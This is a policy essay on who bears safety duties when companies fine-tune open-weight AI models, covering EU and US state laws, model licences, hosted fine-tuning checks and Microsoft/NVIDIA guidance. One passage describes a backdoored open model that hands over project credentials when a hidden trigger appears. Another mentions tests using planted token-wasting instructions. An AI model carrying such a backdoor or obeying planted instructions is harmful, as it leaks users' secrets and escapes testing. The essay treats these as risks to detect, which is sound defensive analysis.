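A company can fall under the AI Act because of what its product does, no matter how little it trained the model. The retailer's assistant counts as an AI system, and the retailer must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but this duty does not concern which requests the assistant refuses.

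Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown reports that the EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Under the Commission's draft guidance, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. If a company sells a fine-tuned model as a general assistant and does not exclude uses such as ranking job applicants, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the model's purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model to screen applicants will therefore face far more scrutiny than the retailer, even if the two training jobs are the same size.

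A new EU ban applies much more directly to lost refusals. It prohibits systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban applies to images, video and audio, and according to Mayer Brown it also covers a company that puts a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such content. A furniture company that fine-tuned an image generator on photographs of sofas, and accidentally weakened its refusals, could breach the ban if it had no other safeguard. The rule sets no compute threshold and prescribes no particular test, but it would give the company a strong reason to test the finished model.

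The guidelines on general-purpose models do not cover liability, which other laws govern. Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that customers who relied on the original model being safe could face legal claims. Its example was a school app whose maker did not realise that customising the model had removed the model's safety measures. An injured person's lawyer would presumably ask why the company had not run an inexpensive test for a risk researchers had been publishing about since 2023.

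### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a start-up that spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model would not qualify.

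Under the assumptions above, training Composer 2 and the model it was built from took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in total, less than a quarter of California's threshold. Based on this model alone, Cursor could therefore be a provider with heavy duties in Europe but not a frontier developer in California, where it is based.

California's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including publishing a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Harvey, with revenue running at about $350 million a year, would be exempt from the heaviest duties even if it trained models at frontier scale.

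New York and Illinois also target the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same $500 million revenue threshold for New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Covered companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In Illinois, SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may improve the models that other companies start from, but they will not show how those models change after a customer trains them.

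### Licences

A developer that publishes its weights could use the licence to require a safety test after fine-tuning. The common licences don't include this requirement. They cover credit, permitted uses and, in some cases, payment.

| Licence | Models that use it | What a company must do after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss, many Qwen models | Keep the licence and notices, and mark changed files, when distributing the model |
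| MIT | Several DeepSeek models | Keep the copyright notice when distributing the model |
| Llama 3 community licences | Llama 3 to 3.3 | Follow Meta's list of prohibited uses, credit Llama, and begin the new model's name with "Llama" when distributing it |
| Gemma terms of use | Gemma 1 to 3 | Pass on Google's restrictions on use and mark changed files |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | Make a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling models as a service above $20 million in revenue |

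The Apache and MIT conditions apply when a company distributes copies of the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access does not distribute copies, so it does not have to tell customers which model it started from. This helps explain how a company like Intercom can lawfully keep the origin of its model secret.

Lists of prohibited uses create a duty that covers only a company's own conduct. A company that ships a fine-tuned Llama model, for instance, agrees not to use it for fraud or weapons. It can keep that promise while its model answers anyone who asks about either subject.

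NVIDIA's Open Model License permits commercial use and lets companies create and distribute modified versions of its models. Earlier versions of the licence were stricter than most and ended a company's rights if it made a safety guardrail less effective without replacing it with a similar one. A court would have to decide whether accidental damage to trained refusals counts. Such a clause would give a company a reason to compare its model with the original, although the licensor would rarely find out if the company failed to do so.

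A licence can also affect what the original developer must give the company. Under the AI Act, providers that release a model under a free licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for companies that build on it, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission does not accept a licence as free if it lets the developer restrict the model's use or charge for it. Kimi K3's licence seems to fail that test because of its revenue clause, so a European company that builds on the model should be entitled to documentation from Moonshot. That documentation would help the company compare the model before and after the change, but the company would still have to test the changed model itself.

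### Checks by hosted services

Hosted fine-tuning is the only common arrangement in which the provider tests the finished model whether or not the customer wants the test. Microsoft and OpenAI have run such tests as conditions of service, which a provider can change at will. The tests still protect an inattentive retailer more than any law does, because the retailer doesn't need to know that the problem exists.

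Checking the training data cannot replace testing the changed model, because harmless data will pass the check and can still weaken the model's safeguards. Stanford HAI suggested that providers repeat the original safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job and inspect customers' data automatically, though inspection would reduce privacy somewhat. It also recommended warning customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, which is the cheapest of its proposals and would reach the companies that mean no harm.

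The law is less clear about who counts as the modifier when a provider trains a private copy for a customer. The Commission would decide case by case, and a footnote in its guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The provider keeps the weights, so it could be responsible even though the customer chose the data. With a service such as Tinker, which trains open-weight models, the customer may itself be responsible if it takes the finished weights. As OpenAI withdraws from fine-tuning and more companies download weights instead, fewer will face a compulsory check at any stage.

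### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced the most directly relevant industry document on 16 October, guidance written by Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Markovic reports that, besides warning about fine-tuning, the guidance divides the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

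The guidance recommends checking where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A developer can attach a cryptographic signature to its files, which lets a company confirm that nobody has altered them since. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Behavioural tests cannot replace this step. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in a small open model. A particular trigger made the model hand over project credentials, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

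A signature doesn't help much with accidental safety loss, however. It can prove that a model is exactly the file the retailer's engineer produced, but that model may refuse only half as many harmful requests as it did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the original developer's signature no longer matches them. A company that buys a fine-tuned model needs a new signature from whoever fine-tuned it and test results for that version.

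Model Risk Bench, a set of tests from NVIDIA and its partners, is meant to supply such results. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes it as an open suite released alongside the October guidance, with tests for each category of risk. *助力AI管控* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 1 December NVIDIA recommended a workflow in which a company chooses a model, measures its risks, trains it to reduce them and then measures again.

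That last step is the before-and-after comparison missing from the laws and licences. Cisco contributed models and tools for content safety, code security and tracing a model's origin. The interpretability company Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on monitors meant to detect harmful intent in a model's internal activity. These monitors could suit fine-tuned models, which often still represent a request as harmful internally after they have stopped refusing it.

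The guidance covers more than refusals. Scale AI tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with planted instructions designed to waste tokens. The model ignored 47% of them before extra training and 93% afterwards. In another test, the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning pointed out missing facts 86% of the time with reasoning on and 37% of the time with reasoning off. A retailer might care more about these failures than about a model's failure to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, because they cost money or mislead customers in ordinary use.

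Following the guidance is voluntary. Companies with a security department are the most likely to read a 30-part list of risks, but also the most likely to have tested their models already. NVIDIA and Scale AI benefit from the guidance because it presents open-weight models as manageable and recommends the kind of extra training that Scale AI sells. However, experiments by researchers with no such commercial interest support its central claim, that a model can perform its task well even after becoming less safe.

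### Whether duties should follow the change

The main argument for putting a duty on whoever changes a model is that they have information the original developer lacks. Only the retailer has both its training data and the finished model, and a developer that published its weights a year earlier cannot test a version it has never seen. The Commission accepts a form of this argument for the largest modifications because it considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they will change systemic risk. Stanford HAI similarly urged policymakers to focus on downstream use, information sharing and risk reduction rather than on whether a model is open or closed.

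The opposing argument is that rules aimed at dangerous modifications could restrict open models in general. Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, reported in July that those two companies and Meta had joined more than 20 technology companies in making this appeal to American policymakers. All three have a commercial stake in open models. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body without such a stake, also credits open-weight models with making AI more transparent, letting many more people test it and reducing market concentration. It also warns that harmful capabilities can spread irreversibly and that people can remove a model's safeguards quickly and cheaply.

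These positions conflict less than they appear to. A duty to test a modified model before selling it would not stop anyone from publishing weights, and Microsoft and NVIDIA already advise their customers to do this testing. The main disagreement is over who should have the duty. If it applied to everyone who fine-tunes, it would cover students and hobbyists, and no regulator could check the many thousands of versions on Hugging Face. Limiting it to companies that offer a fine-tuned model to the public would remove most of that burden. Testing would take the retailer about $20 of computing and an afternoon of one person's time, which is very little compared with the cost of running a website.

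A duty to test that doesn't specify which tests to use could also become a formality, because a company could choose the benchmark and judge most likely to pass its model. Regulators could prevent this by naming the tests, but companies would then train their models to pass them.

Setting a pass mark is harder still. Suppose a rule allowed harmful replies to rise by no more than five percentage points. A company that started with a safe model and raised its rate from 0.3% to 6% would fail, while one that started with a model like the old Mistral and raised its rate from 44.8% to 46% would pass. A fixed ceiling would avoid that result, but it would also make the company responsible for the original developer's choices. A rule could address both problems by requiring the company to publish the scores from before and after fine-tuning, so that customers could see how safe the product is and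 how much of its safety the fine-tuning removed.
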